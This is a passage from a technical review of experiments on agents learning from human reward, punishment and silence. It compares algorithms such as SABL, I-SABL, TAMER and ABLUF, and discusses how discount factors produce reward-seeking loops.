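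The simulated trainers misjudged 5% of steps (ε = 0.05) and had silence rates of 0.1 and 0.9, as in the earlier examples. SABL, which must be told the trainer's strategy, learned from each trainer under the correct assumption and under each of the two incorrect ones. I-SABL, which infers the strategy, started with all three strategies as possibilities. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner ranked the intended policy as most likely, and the average number of explicit signals up to that point, with 95% confidence intervals.

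| Trainer | Learner's assumption | Steps | Explicit signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced (correct) | 46.7 ± 9.3 | 40.5 ± 8.1 |
| Balanced | None (infers the strategy) | 44.4 ± 11.7 | 39.1 ± 10.4 |
| Balanced | Reward-focused | 67.3 ± 21.1 | 60.0 ± 19.3 |
| Balanced | Punishment-focused | 65.6 ± 20.6 | 58.1 ± 18.5 |
| Reward-focused | Reward-focused (correct) | 65.0 ± 23.8 | 50.8 ± 20.4 |
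| Reward-focused | None (infers the strategy) | 68.7 ± 20.5 | 54.1 ± 17.7 |
| Reward-focused | Balanced | 152.8 ± 27.9 | 71.4 ± 18.2 |
| Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Most runs failed | – |
| Punishment-focused | Punishment-focused (correct) | 51.3 ± 17.9 | 11.1 ± 2.8 |
| Punishment-focused | None (infers the strategy) | 76.2 ± 25.4 | 14.8 ± 3.9 |
| Punishment-focused | Balanced | 190.9 ± 27.3 | 37.4 ± 4.5 |
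| Punishment-focused | Reward-focused | Most runs failed | – |

When the learner knows the trainer's strategy, the experiment doesn't establish that any strategy is faster than the others. The averages range from 46.7 to 65 steps, but the intervals overlap widely. The punishment-focused trainer did send about a quarter as many signals as the balanced one, and the intervals for those counts are far apart. The balanced and reward-focused trainers did not clearly differ in how many signals they sent.

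When the learner has to infer the strategy, it seems to learn somewhat faster from balanced feedback, taking 24 fewer steps on average than with reward-focused feedback and 32 fewer than with punishment-focused feedback. If the runs were independent, the margins of error on those differences are about 24 and 28 steps, so both differences barely exceed them. Having to infer the strategy added few steps with the balanced and reward-focused trainers, but with the punishment-focused trainer the average rose by about half, from 51.3 to 76.2 steps. The intervals with and without inference overlap for all three trainers, but they are too wide to rule out a slowdown.

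All of these counts are small for a grid of 225 squares, most of which the agent can't have visited. Peng, Loftin and colleagues explain in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* that an agent that learns a goal and can plan a route to it will act correctly even in places where it has never had feedback.

Planning also helps to explain the very low number of punishments. Loftin and colleagues do not report how many wrong steps the agent took, but it can be estimated from the averages. A punishment-focused trainer with these settings signals after 14% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones, so 11.1 signals in 51.3 steps imply about five wrong steps. The same calculation gives about seven for the reward-focused trainer, and the figures barely change when the learner infers the strategy. The agent was therefore right roughly nine times in ten while it was still learning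 the task, presumably because many of the 192 policies prescribe the same next move. A learner that did not start with these policies would make more mistakes and receive more punishments.

### Wrong assumptions about the strategy

A wrong assumption about the trainer's strategy has a limited effect when the trainer is balanced, because she signals after nine steps in ten and SABL interprets an explicit signal the same way whatever strategy it assumes. The averages rose by about 20 steps, but given the intervals, there may be no real effect.

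SABL with a balanced assumption ignores silence, which slows learning from one-sided trainers. It needed more than twice as many steps with the reward-focused trainer and nearly four times as many with the punishment-focused one. These differences are well outside the intervals.

The agent learned more slowly with the punishment-focused trainer but seems to have made fewer mistakes. By the same arithmetic as before, it took about 15 wrong steps with that trainer and roughly 80 with the reward-focused one. The reward-focused trainer usually stayed silent after a wrong step, and the agent disregarded silence, so it had little reason to change course. With the punishment-focused trainer, the agent mostly behaved well, but without feedback it could not rule out other policies that would have taken the same steps. Someone who cares about the agent's behaviour during training would prefer the punishment-focused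 trainer.

Assuming the opposite strategy was far more damaging. In most runs the learner never found the intended policy, because it took silence to mean the opposite of what the trainer intended. A designer who can't find out the trainer's strategy therefore has good reason to infer it, or at least to ignore silence, rather than guess that the strategy is reward-focused or punishment-focused.

### Trainers between the extremes

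The grid experiment used only three fixed strategies. In further simulations, Loftin and colleagues varied the two silence rates from 0 to 0.8, keeping their sum at or below 1. The tasks were contextual bandits with 2 to 20 situations and 2 to 4 actions, and the trainer's error rate was higher, at 0.2. They compared I-SABL with a SABL learner that assumed a balanced trainer.

I-SABL's advantage grew gradually as the trainer's two silence rates moved apart, as the theory predicts. Interpreting silence therefore also helps with trainers who are not extreme. When the two rates were equal, I-SABL performed about as well as the algorithms it was compared with.

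These learners chose actions at random while keeping a running estimate of the target policy. This isolates how much each one learns from the same kind of experience, but it removes the risk that an agent settles into a wrong action that receives no feedback. It also removes punishment-focused feedback's advantage of needing fewer signals, which depends on the agent already acting mostly correctly.

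### A teacher that only punishes

The learners so far treat feedback as evidence. Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, tested punishment on a numeric learner that adds up its rewards. The student was a hunter chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and it lost 1 point for every step before the capture. The teacher was a program that had already played 20,000 rounds of the game. It subtracted further points from the student's reward under one of three schedules:

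| Schedule | When the teacher punishes | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Any suboptimal action | Whenever the student departs from the action the teacher rates best; 10 points | Much faster at first, then levelled off below an untaught learner |
| Worst action only | When the student picks the action the teacher rates lowest of the four; 10 points | Smaller gain in speed, but better results than the teacher's throughout |
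| In proportion | By 10 times the shortfall in value against the teacher's best action | Faster learning, without clear harm later |

Reid suspects that the strict teacher held its student back by continuing to punish small departures that were improvements. Any competent but imperfect trainer runs this risk. A teacher that punishes only the worst action leaves the student free to surpass it, and a proportional teacher barely punishes a near miss. Reid preferred the worst-action schedule because proportional punishment requires the teacher to assess every step, which is a drawback if advice is hard to obtain.

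Reid also varied the size of the punishment. Under one of the two fixed-penalty schedules, larger punishments sped up early learning but hindered the student after about 15,000 rounds. Under the other, larger punishments helped throughout. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which schedule produced which result. Reid attributes the lack of later harm to competent students rarely taking the worst possible action, an explanation that fits only the worst-action schedule.

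When Reid kept the worst-action punishment and added a reward for each action the teacher considered best, learning slowed severely and may have stopped altogether. Reid guesses that the student ignored the prey and returned to states where it had happened to choose well, which is the positive circuit described by Knox and Stone. The game didn't discount future reward. If the added reward was also 10 points, a student that alternated between best and mediocre steps would gain 9 points on each best step and lose 1 on each mediocre one for as long as it avoided catching the prey.

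This result does not show that balanced feedback is worse in general. The teacher rewarded every best action but punished only the worst one, so mediocre steps carried almost no penalty. The game also suits punishment unusually well, because a round can end only in a capture and the student cannot escape punishment by ending it in a harmful way.

### Comparisons of feedback sign from 2025 and 2026

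Two more recent experiments separate positive from negative feedback, though neither simulates a trainer who teaches a live agent. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) had an agent generate its own feedback. If the agent sets out for point B but ends up at point C, it learns from its actions as a successful example of reaching C. It also penalizes the same actions as a way of reaching B, according to how far it estimates C is from B. It learns to estimate this distance from its own travels.

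Combining positive and negative feedback worked best. With positive feedback alone, the agent got stuck imitating its own early habits, and with negative feedback alone it learned slowly. The slow learning fits the theory for single decisions, in which a punishment usually gives the learner less information than a reward. However, the "negative" feedback is a score between 0 and 1 rather than pure punishment, so a journey that ends near B counts in favour of the actions that led there.

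*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) found much less need for positive feedback. The agents learned from stored demonstrations, some good and some flawed, with feedback attached to individual steps. Punishing an action makes the agent less likely to choose it, rewarding an action makes the agent less likely to choose any other, and giving no feedback has no effect.

In three simulated locomotion tasks, a program punished steps that broke a speed limit and never gave rewards. Compared with the same algorithms without feedback, this cut the share of steps over the limit by up to 98% for a swimming robot and by roughly three quarters for a hopping one. The reduction for a walking robot was up to 76%, but Poole and Lee had also added positive feedback to every step of the good demonstrations in that task. In a navigation task where a person had rated the flawed demonstrations,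 removing all the positive ratings made a negligible difference. With equal numbers of good and flawed demonstrations, the agent reached the goal in 98.8% of attempts with both positive and negative ratings and in 99.3% with negative ratings alone.

Poole and Lee conclude that negative feedback gives their method its advantage. But their agents also had good demonstrations showing them what to do, so they needed punishment only to learn what to avoid. The comparison also did not test positive feedback alone. The walking robot had 3⁶ = 729 possible actions, and punishing one of them gives little information about which other action to take. Adding positive feedback improved this robot's results, which suggests that positive feedback can still matter.

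### Consistency and frequency

A punishment-focused trainer may be able to teach with a quarter of the signals, which raises the question of how much the number of signals matters compared with their accuracy. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) separately varied how often a simulated trainer gave advice, how often that advice was sound and how often the robot followed it. The trainer advised the robot on its next action in a table-cleaning task, so its signals were instructions rather than rewards or punishments.

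The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. When the trainer advised on a quarter of steps and was correct 80% of the time, the robot did about as well as it did with no advice. Advice that was correct 95% of the time worked about as well as perfect advice. When only 75% of the advice was correct, giving it more often slightly reduced the robot's total reward.

The sharp threshold is partly due to the task and the learner. A single bad instruction could ruin an attempt, for example by making the robot reach for an object when its hand was full. The robot also acted on advice without weighing it, so its only protection against bad advice was to disobey at random. SABL would handle the same error rate better, because at ε = 0.2 a reward still multiplies the odds that an action is correct by four.

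Cruz and colleagues also found that the agent that earned the most reward was not the best teacher. It had specialised in the shortest route, so it had learned little about situations away from that route and gave poor advice there. An agent with broader experience taught better, despite earning much less reward. A specialist's errors cluster in particular situations, whereas the simulated trainers of Loftin and colleagues make random errors, which repeated feedback eventually corrects.

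Consistent feedback does not guarantee success either. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game where players find three cards that match or differ in prescribed ways. All of them gave partial credit for failures, but for different reasons. Some gave credit for the number of cards that belonged to the solution, some for the number of rules the selection satisfied, and most for both.

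Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, used it to score 10 million simulated boards, and trained a separate neural network on each person's formula. The networks' final accuracy on new boards averaged 62.9% and ranged from 3.2% to 100%. A board of eight cards has 56 possible selections, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. People who knew more about machine learning or the game did not produce significantly better teaching formulas.

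This result is notable because nearly all sensible formulas agree on the best move. Only the correct selection satisfies every rule and contains all three solution cards, so it gets the top score whichever factor a person values. The networks evidently differed in how easily they learned the scores. One plausible reason is that a network can check the rules from the three chosen cards alone, but has to solve the whole board to identify the solution cards. The study varied partial credit, not the balance of reward and punishment, but it shows that two strategies with the same goal can lead to very different learning even when the scoring is perfectly consistent.

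### What simulated trainers leave out

Loftin and colleagues' simulated trainers produce feedback from the same equations that SABL and I-SABL use to interpret it, and the learner knows the error rate. In the grid, the trainer's strategy was always one of the three that I-SABL considers, and the task was always one of its 192. The results therefore show how well these methods work when their model of the trainer is correct, but can't test whether that model fits people. Even within the model, Loftin and colleagues leave open how a higher error rate would affect the comparison in the grid. More mistakes would make the strategy harder for I-SABL to estimate, but knowing the strategy could also help it recover from them.

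Simulated trainers don't tire of giving rewards, hesitate over doubtful actions or press a key one step too late. They also keep the same strategy throughout. Peng and colleagues state this assumption, along with the assumption that the strategy is the same in every situation, and ask whether real users would tire of giving rewards. If users did change their strategy in this way, it would most affect the learners that did best here, because they rely on interpreting the absence of feedback.

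*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accepts simulated trainers as a way to save time in early development, but warns that results with them can differ from results with people. It calls for more research into which features of human feedback the simulations lack. Effort is probably one of them. A simulated trainer gives rewards and punishments equally readily and without effort, so the grid experiment can show how many signals a punishment-focused strategy saves, but not whether a person would find that strategy easier to keep up.

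## Experiments with human trainers on reading silence

Loftin and colleagues also tested their learners with people, in two online studies published in 2015. Volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats off a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points, three along each edge of the screen, and the dog ran from the centre towards one of the four edges. If it picked the rat's edge, the rat fled. The task was a contextual bandit with twelve situations and four actions. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and pressed a button when she considered it trained.

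The volunteers came from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online communities for dog trainers, one of them a Facebook group about positive reinforcement. Each new dog started from scratch with a different learning algorithm, in random order.

| Study | Learner | Treatment of silence | Sessions that reached a fully correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | Ignores it | 53% |
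| First | M-0 | Ignores it | 17% |
| First | M+0 | Scores it as zero | 19% |
| Second | I-SABL | Infers its meaning | 50% |
| Second | SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | Ignores it | 23% |

### SABL against two numeric learners

In the first study, 71 of the 126 users finished training at least one dog. M-0 and M+0 are the two averaging learners modelled on TAMER and COBOT.

SABL and M-0 both ignored silence, so reading it can't explain SABL's large lead. The two differ in how they combine explicit signals. M-0 averages them, so it gives an action that the trainer has punished five times the same −1 as one she has punished once, while SABL's evidence against the action accumulates. M-0 also adds up all the signals in an episode, while SABL keeps only the last.

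Suppose a trainer presses the punishment key three times, but so late that the punishments are assigned to the dog's next move, which is correct. Under M-0, the average for that move falls to −3. If she then punishes every wrong move once, the wrong moves stay at −1 and the dog never returns to the correct one. SABL counts the three presses as a single punishment, so the dog tries the correct move again after a few more mistakes.

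Such slips probably mattered. Loftin and colleagues estimate that 8.5% of the explicit signals in the two studies were wrong, and one participant mentioned having bad timing at first. But they didn't test the two differences separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Scoring silence as zero made almost no difference. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier report on the same studies, Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain that a score of zero is ambiguous. It is higher than −1, so perhaps the learner should repeat its action, but lower than +1, so perhaps it should try another.

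The percentages in the table are based on a strict criterion, under which one unlearned situation out of twelve counts as a failure. If the situations were equally hard and independent, a 53% rate of complete success would correspond to about 95% accuracy on each, and a 17% rate to about 86%. SABL also needed significantly fewer steps than the numeric learners to get three quarters of the policy right, to get all of it right, and to reach the point where the user stopped.

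Two features of the data call for some caution. The analysis includes only sessions that the user ended by pressing the button, and 44% of the volunteers never completed one. If people were more likely to walk away from a slow learner, the remaining sessions flatter M-0 and M+0. The 71 people also produced 144 sessions between them, yet the significance tests treat every session as independent. (The number of people is itself slightly uncertain, because Loftin and colleagues give a combined total of 105 for the two studies, while their separate figures add up to 97.)

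### Inferring what silence means

The second study tested reading silence directly by comparing I-SABL with SABL. Of its 43 users, 26 completed at least one session. The two learners did not differ significantly in the steps they took to get half or three quarters of the policy right. After that I-SABL did better, as the theory predicts. It took significantly fewer steps to reach a fully correct policy, and it reached one in about twice as many sessions as SABL did.

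Both learners use the same relative weights for explicit signals, so I-SABL's advantage must come largely from the silent episodes. The trainers' silence therefore carried information about the correct action, which implies that they stayed silent at different rates after right and wrong actions. Each trainer trained the algorithms in random order, so differences between trainers can't easily explain the result.

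SABL reached a fully correct policy in 23% of sessions, down from 53% in the first study. The task and SABL's assumption about the trainer were the same, so the difference probably came from the participants. All but four participants in the second study had experience training dogs, and about three quarters of sessions began with reward-focused teaching, compared with 44% in the first study. SABL ignored the silence of reward-focused trainers, so it had fewer signals to learn from.

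This is indirect evidence that reward-focused teaching slows down a learner that ignores silence, and the simulations also support it. However, the two groups of volunteers may also have differed in patience, accuracy or familiarity with the interface. Comparing reward-focused with balanced sessions under the same learner would have been a more direct test, but Loftin and colleagues don't break down the learning results by strategy. They also left M-0 and M+0 out of the second study, so their expectation that both would have done worse, as SABL did, is untested.

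I-SABL still failed to learn a fully correct policy in half its sessions. Changes in trainers' strategies may explain some of these failures, because I-SABL assumes a fixed strategy. One participant began by rewarding every correct move, then rewarded only some of them once the dog had improved, and gave no feedback on wrong moves throughout. This trainer's silence reliably indicated a wrong move early on but was much weaker evidence later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* suggests that trainers may taper their feedback in response to the agent's progress or because they are tired, in which case silence has little to do with the action.

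### Telling teachers how the agent will take silence

Cederborg and colleagues instead told their 26 teachers what silence would mean. They used policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues had tested only with a simulated teacher. In policy shaping, the agent also learns from the task's own rewards, here the score in a small game of Pac-Man. The teacher's labels affect which moves the agent chooses but not the score it tries to maximise.

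At each step, the agent has two sets of probabilities for its possible moves, one from its own experience and one from the labels. It multiplies them together and rescales the result to sum to 1. Cederborg and colleagues assumed that 70% of labels were correct, so one "correct" label gives a move a weight of 0.7, one "bad" label gives it 0.3, and no label gives it 0.5. If all four moves are equally likely based on experience, one "correct" label raises the chance of a move from 25% to 32%, and one "bad" label lowers it to 17%. If a move has a 90% chance based on experience, a "bad" label only lowers it to 84%. Labels therefore guide the agent early on and matter less as it becomes sure of its own estimates.

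Everyone judged the same recorded games, on two boards. The teachers first judged videos with no guidance about silence. Each then received one of two new instructions and judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked different:

- Thirteen teachers learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had chosen the best action. In effect this asks for punishment-focused teaching.
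- The other thirteen learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were to press "correct" when it was doing reasonably well, and "bad" only when they were sure of a serious mistake. In effect this asks for reward-focused teaching.

The agent would eventually master these boards without help, so the researchers measured its average score over 1,000 games of learning. The comparison of instructions appears to have used explicit labels only:

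| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 ± 2 | 354 ± 7 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 ± 2 | 372 ± 5 |
| People, no guidance about silence | 462 ± 1 | 413 ± 4 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 ± 2 | 371 ± 5 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 ± 2 | 410 ± 6 |

Reward-focused instructions gave better results than punishment-focused ones on both boards, by 12 and 39 points. This advantage is less certain than it looks, because the margins of error are based on 390 learning runs per group, and those runs came from only 13 teachers. If the spread in scores came entirely from differences between teachers, the margins on the two gaps would be about 14 and 42 points, slightly more than the gaps themselves. The correct margins are presumably between these and the original ones, because runs with the same labels also vary.

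The instructions also differed in strictness. Teachers in the punishment-focused group had to criticise any move that Pac-Man could have improved on, even if it would still win the game, while those in the reward-focused group could approve anything reasonable. The simulated teacher had only one winning policy to judge by and criticised other winning moves, and its labels were less useful than those of the unguided teachers. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the unguided teachers did better because they accepted several ways of winning. The punishment-focused instructions may have made teachers less tolerant of such alternatives, which could have made their labels less useful.

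The researchers then varied how the agent treated silence, which made up about 30% of the unguided teachers' responses. The agent learned better when it counted silence as approval than when it used the other interpretations. Counting silence as approval also worked better than counting it as disapproval for both groups with special instructions, even the one told that silence meant "bad". These results don't support the summary of the study in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, which says the agent needs to adjust its interpretation to the instructions.

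These experiments don't prove that people mean silence as approval. In a check with no human feedback, the researchers labelled every recorded move "good" or every one "bad", and the "good" labels helped the agent significantly more. Pac-Man played better than chance in the videos, so any rule that favoured the recorded moves, including reading silence as approval, gave the agent something useful to imitate. The result might have been reversed if the videos had shown a bad player.

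### Rewards for actions that are only nearly right

The tolerance of the Pac-Man teachers is also a problem for I-SABL, which treats a nearly optimal action and a terrible one as equally likely to earn a reward. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) object that trainers often reward actions that are good but not the best, especially when they aren't sure which action is best. They describe I-SABL as assuming that only the best action earns a reward, which is slightly too strong because I-SABL allows for mistaken rewards.

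Their alternative, a learner called ABLUF, places the actions on a scale and lets feedback depend on the distance d between the agent's action and the one the trainer prefers:

chance of reward = r × e^(−d²/2σ²)

chance of punishment = p × [1 − 0.99 × e^(−d²/2σ²)]

Silence takes up the rest. Here r is the trainer's chance of rewarding her preferred action, and p is the highest chance of punishment, which she approaches for actions far from it. The number σ sets her tolerance: the larger it is, the further an action can be from the best one and still earn a reward. (The paper writes r and p as μ+ and μ−, symbols that stand for rates of silence in the model of Loftin and colleagues.)

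A reward-focused trainer with r = 0.9, p = 0.1 and σ = 1 would respond as follows, by direct calculation:

| Distance from the preferred action | Reward | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | under 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 79% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Silence now becomes gradually more likely the further the action is from the best one. Explicit rewards are also weaker evidence of which action is best. After one reward, the action next to the rewarded one is still 61% as likely to be the best as the rewarded action. Under I-SABL with an error rate of 0.1, the setting that He and colleagues used for comparison, it would be only 11% as likely.

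ABLUF isn't given r, p or σ in advance. It first holds σ fixed and uses expectation maximisation to find the most likely preferred actions, averaging over possible values of r and p much as I-SABL averages over silence rates. It then compares each action's observed rates of reward and punishment with the rates the current σ predicts, and adjusts σ to reduce the mismatch. It repeats both steps after each new response.

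Forty trainers each taught three learners a new version of the dog-and-rat task, in random order and without knowing which was which. The learners were ABLUF, I-SABL and UCB, a numeric learner that adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The rat appeared at one edge and then ran to one of six points along it. Some points were more likely than others, so the dog's best choice could miss and a poor choice could succeed by luck. With at most 15 steps for each edge, ABLUF finished sooner, caught more rats per step and ended closer to the best policy than either of the others (all p < 0.01).

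In the second experiment, 40 students taught a system their preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking, with ten levels to choose from. In a fourth condition, they set the lamp themselves:

| Method | Steps per activity | Total squared distance from the preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 14.7 | 40.5 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 | 23.2 |
| Setting the lamp directly | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| ABLUF | 6.0 | 13.3 |

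ABLUF even did better than letting people set the light themselves. He et al. report that people with free control tended to overshoot, going from much too bright to very dark before they settled. But a person's preferred level was just the one they accepted at the end of each part, after a minute in that light. If someone accepted a nearby level instead of holding out for their favourite, the learner would have looked more accurate than it was.

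Both experiments support the objection to I-SABL in tasks where neighbouring actions are similar, such as choosing a light level. It's less clear what ABLUF would gain in the original dog task, where running to a wrong edge fails no matter how close it is to the right one. The results also don't isolate the effect of how ABLUF treats silence, since it also learns about neighbouring actions from every reward and punishment. In the lighting experiment, participants pressed a button marked "No Feedback", so the system never had to infer whether a silent person was paying attention.

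In simulations, ABLUF also did better than I-SABL and UCB when trainers' response rates were random, as long as the best action was the most likely to be rewarded and the least likely to be punished. The advantage therefore doesn't require trainers to follow the exact curves in the model.

### The missing experiment

The volunteer studies randomised the algorithm but let trainers choose their own strategies, which is their main limit as evidence about reward and punishment. They can show that I-SABL learned better than SABL from the same pool of people, but not that a given person would have taught better by rewarding more or punishing less. Dog trainers, for example, were more likely to be reward-focused, but they may also have been better at timing their signals. The experiments by He and colleagues have the same limit because they also compared learners and let trainers choose how to teach.

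A direct test would randomly assign people to reward-only, punishment-only or balanced teaching and measure what the agent learned. It would need several learners, since the theory predicts that the harm from one-sided feedback depends on how the learner treats silence. A short search, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no such experiment.

The Pac-Man study comes closest, because its two sets of instructions in effect assigned strategies to the teachers. However, Cederborg and colleagues didn't assign teachers to groups at random, but chose the groups to be similar in skill, amount of feedback and positivity. The teachers also judged recordings and never saw the agent respond to their feedback, so the study can't test whether a punishment-focused trainer can send fewer signals as the agent improves.

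In a more recent pilot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm and let them praise or criticise as they liked. In a separate small test in a grid game, the researchers gave TAMER different shares of positive feedback. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, TAMER never scored above −18. A modified version that sometimes turned praise into criticism did better, but its score still had not reached zero after ten rounds.

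Every move in that test received either praise or criticism, so a fixed share of praise could mean praising wrong moves. The result therefore concerns undeserved praise rather than reward-focused teaching. The modification also detects undeserved praise using the game's score, which isn't available when the trainer's signals are the only guide to the task.

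## Experiments with human trainers on tasks with many steps

In six experiments published together in 2015, Knox and Stone studied tasks in which each move changes the next situation and a person's signals are the agent's only reward. The dog and Pac-Man experiments did not test this combination. Knox and Stone let trainers choose their own mix of reward and punishment, and varied how heavily the agent weighted future reward, whether reaching the goal ended the task, and how thoroughly the agent planned.

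Most of the experiments used VI-TAMER, which adds planning to TAMER's predictions of the trainer's feedback. Each key press counts as +1 or −1. Because people take time to react, the agent attributes each press to what it was doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier.

VI-TAMER plans with value iteration (VI), a standard method. The agent knows in advance where each move leads. It sets the value of each position to the highest total it can get from any move there, counting the predicted reward for the move plus the value of the next position multiplied by the discount factor γ. It updates the whole map about 40 times per move, so a new signal from the trainer changes the plan within a few moves. VI-TAMER therefore comes close to maximising the discounted total of the rewards it predicts from the trainer's signals. If it still fails at the task, the cause is probably the objective defined by those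 signals and the discount factor, rather than the agent's planning.

### Recorded feedback at different discount factors

To isolate the effect of the discount factor, Knox and Stone reused feedback from 19 people who had already taught a TAMER agent to solve mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They turned each person's feedback into a fixed reward model, then had new agents learn from each model for 4,000 episodes at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. These agents used a conventional learning algorithm instead of VI-TAMER, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

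At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top in time over the last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. Although the agents did worse at the task at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, they collected more predicted reward per episode with every model.

Many of the agents at γ = 1 performed well at first and then collapsed, which is what a positive circuit would produce. An agent has to find such a circuit before it can exploit it, so its performance gets worse as it learns more. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five repeated roughly the same movements until time ran out.

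The replay has an important weakness because the 19 people had taught an agent with γ at 0 and did not see their cars rocking back and forth forever. If they had, they might have started to punish the cars.

### Live training in a maze

To allow for such adjustments, Knox and Stone next had people train VI-TAMER live. A robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves and each move lasted 0.8 seconds. The trainers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They first steered the frog themselves and then practised training it. One key gave reward and another gave punishment, and several quick presses sent a stronger signal. Nobody told the trainers how to balance reward and punishment. The best half of them would earn a 25% bonus.

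Each trainer got an agent with a randomly chosen discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. An episode ended when the agent reached the water, and the session stopped after five successes or 300 moves. The analysis covers 42 trainers.

The share of agents that reached the goal all five times fell steadily as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, the drop was highly significant at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not significant at 0.7 (p = 0.44). The group sizes and p-values imply that all 10 agents succeeded at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1.

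Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each discount factor and excluded eight in total, six of them from the groups at 0.99 and 1. Their earlier account of the experiment, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, attributes the exclusions to mistyped codes, logging errors and three people who gave almost no feedback. If any of those three gave up because their agent didn't respond, the published results slightly understate the harm of a high discount factor.

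Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, which would keep an undiscounted agent from ever finishing. About half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created one. A trainer's total feedback can be negative while a single loop yields net reward, for instance if she punishes the frog heavily in one dead end but, as it wanders back and forth elsewhere, praises the good steps without punishing the bad ones. The seven trainers who avoided positive circuits all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for every unit of punishment.

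### Why successful agents had received more punishment

The better agents in this experiment received proportionally less reward, contrary to what one would expect. Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had a higher ratio of reward to punishment than every agent that did. The ratio also fell as γ rose, with a rank correlation of −0.54 across all trainers. At γ = 0 all ten trainers gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment than reward.

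Trainers seem to have become more punishing partly because of how their agents behaved. One trainer, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, wrote that the reward key got little response and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Knox and Stone suspect that selection also played a part. If generous trainers fail when γ is high, those who succeed will be the harsher ones. This fits the stronger correlation, −0.76, among trainers whose agents reached the goal.

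These results don't show that punishment caused the successes. Knox and Stone assigned the discount factors at random, but the trainers chose what feedback to give. Trainers who punished more may also have paid closer attention or timed their key presses better.

The agent's behaviour could also have produced the ratio. A frog that paces back and forth steps in the right direction every other move, so a trainer who rewards good steps and ignores bad ones will keep rewarding it until the session ends. A high ratio could then be a result of the agent's failure as well as a cause of it. The ratios also cover different stages of training, because a successful session stopped at the fifth goal while an unsuccessful one could run to 300 moves.

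The theory of positive circuits and the mountain car replay give better grounds than these correlations for thinking that extra punishment can help. The theory predicts it, and the replay shows that the same signals can produce success or failure depending on γ. But the replay changed the discount factor, not the balance of reward and punishment. A more direct test would use the same recorded models, subtract a fixed amount from every predicted reward while keeping γ constant, and check whether the car reaches the top more often. Even then, the result would apply only to agents that add up their rewards in a task with one good ending.

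### The same maze without an ending

Knox and Stone then repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task, with the water leading back to the start. The trainers' instructions stayed the same, and 107 trainers remained after exclusions.

High values of the discount factor γ mostly stopped hurting performance. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times, the highest rate of any group, and success did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1. At γ = 1, only 12 of 23 agents did so. Setting γ to 1 makes little sense in a task that never ends, because every policy that keeps earning reward has an infinite total, so the agent can't rank these policies.

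Successful trainers also no longer punished proportionally more when γ was higher. Below γ = 1, the correlation between the discount factor and their ratio of reward to punishment was close to zero (−0.06). At discount factors up to 0.9, the agents that did better had received proportionally more reward, with rank correlations of about 0.6 or higher. This is no better evidence of causation than the link between punishment and success in the episodic maze, since a good agent gives its trainer more to praise. But the reversal shows that the earlier link depended on how the agent treated the end of the task, so it is not a general fact about teaching.

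If a γ of 0 works about as well as 0.99, a designer might choose 0 and avoid the problem. Knox and Stone therefore tested whether the more far-sighted agents had learned anything beyond the route. They used only agents that had already reached the goal five times and gave each at most 100 moves to reach it under new conditions.

In one test, the agents started from ten squares off the shortest route, some of which they may never have visited. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached it from every square. In the other test, an obstacle blocked the shortest route two squares before the goal:

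| Discount factor | Agents tested | Reached the goal by another route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

No agent with a γ below 0.9 could plan a detour. As the theory suggests, these short-sighted agents had learned only which moves to make along the old route. About half of the agents with a γ of 0.99 could plan a detour, so the trainers had conveyed something about the goal as well as the path, although nobody had asked them to.

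Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could account for some of the gap. The agents also had a complete map. A detour would be harder for an agent that had to learn the layout itself, even if it had learned the goal equally well.

Knox and Stone describe this as the first consistently successful training of a far-sighted agent through live human reward.

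### Updating only the nearby squares

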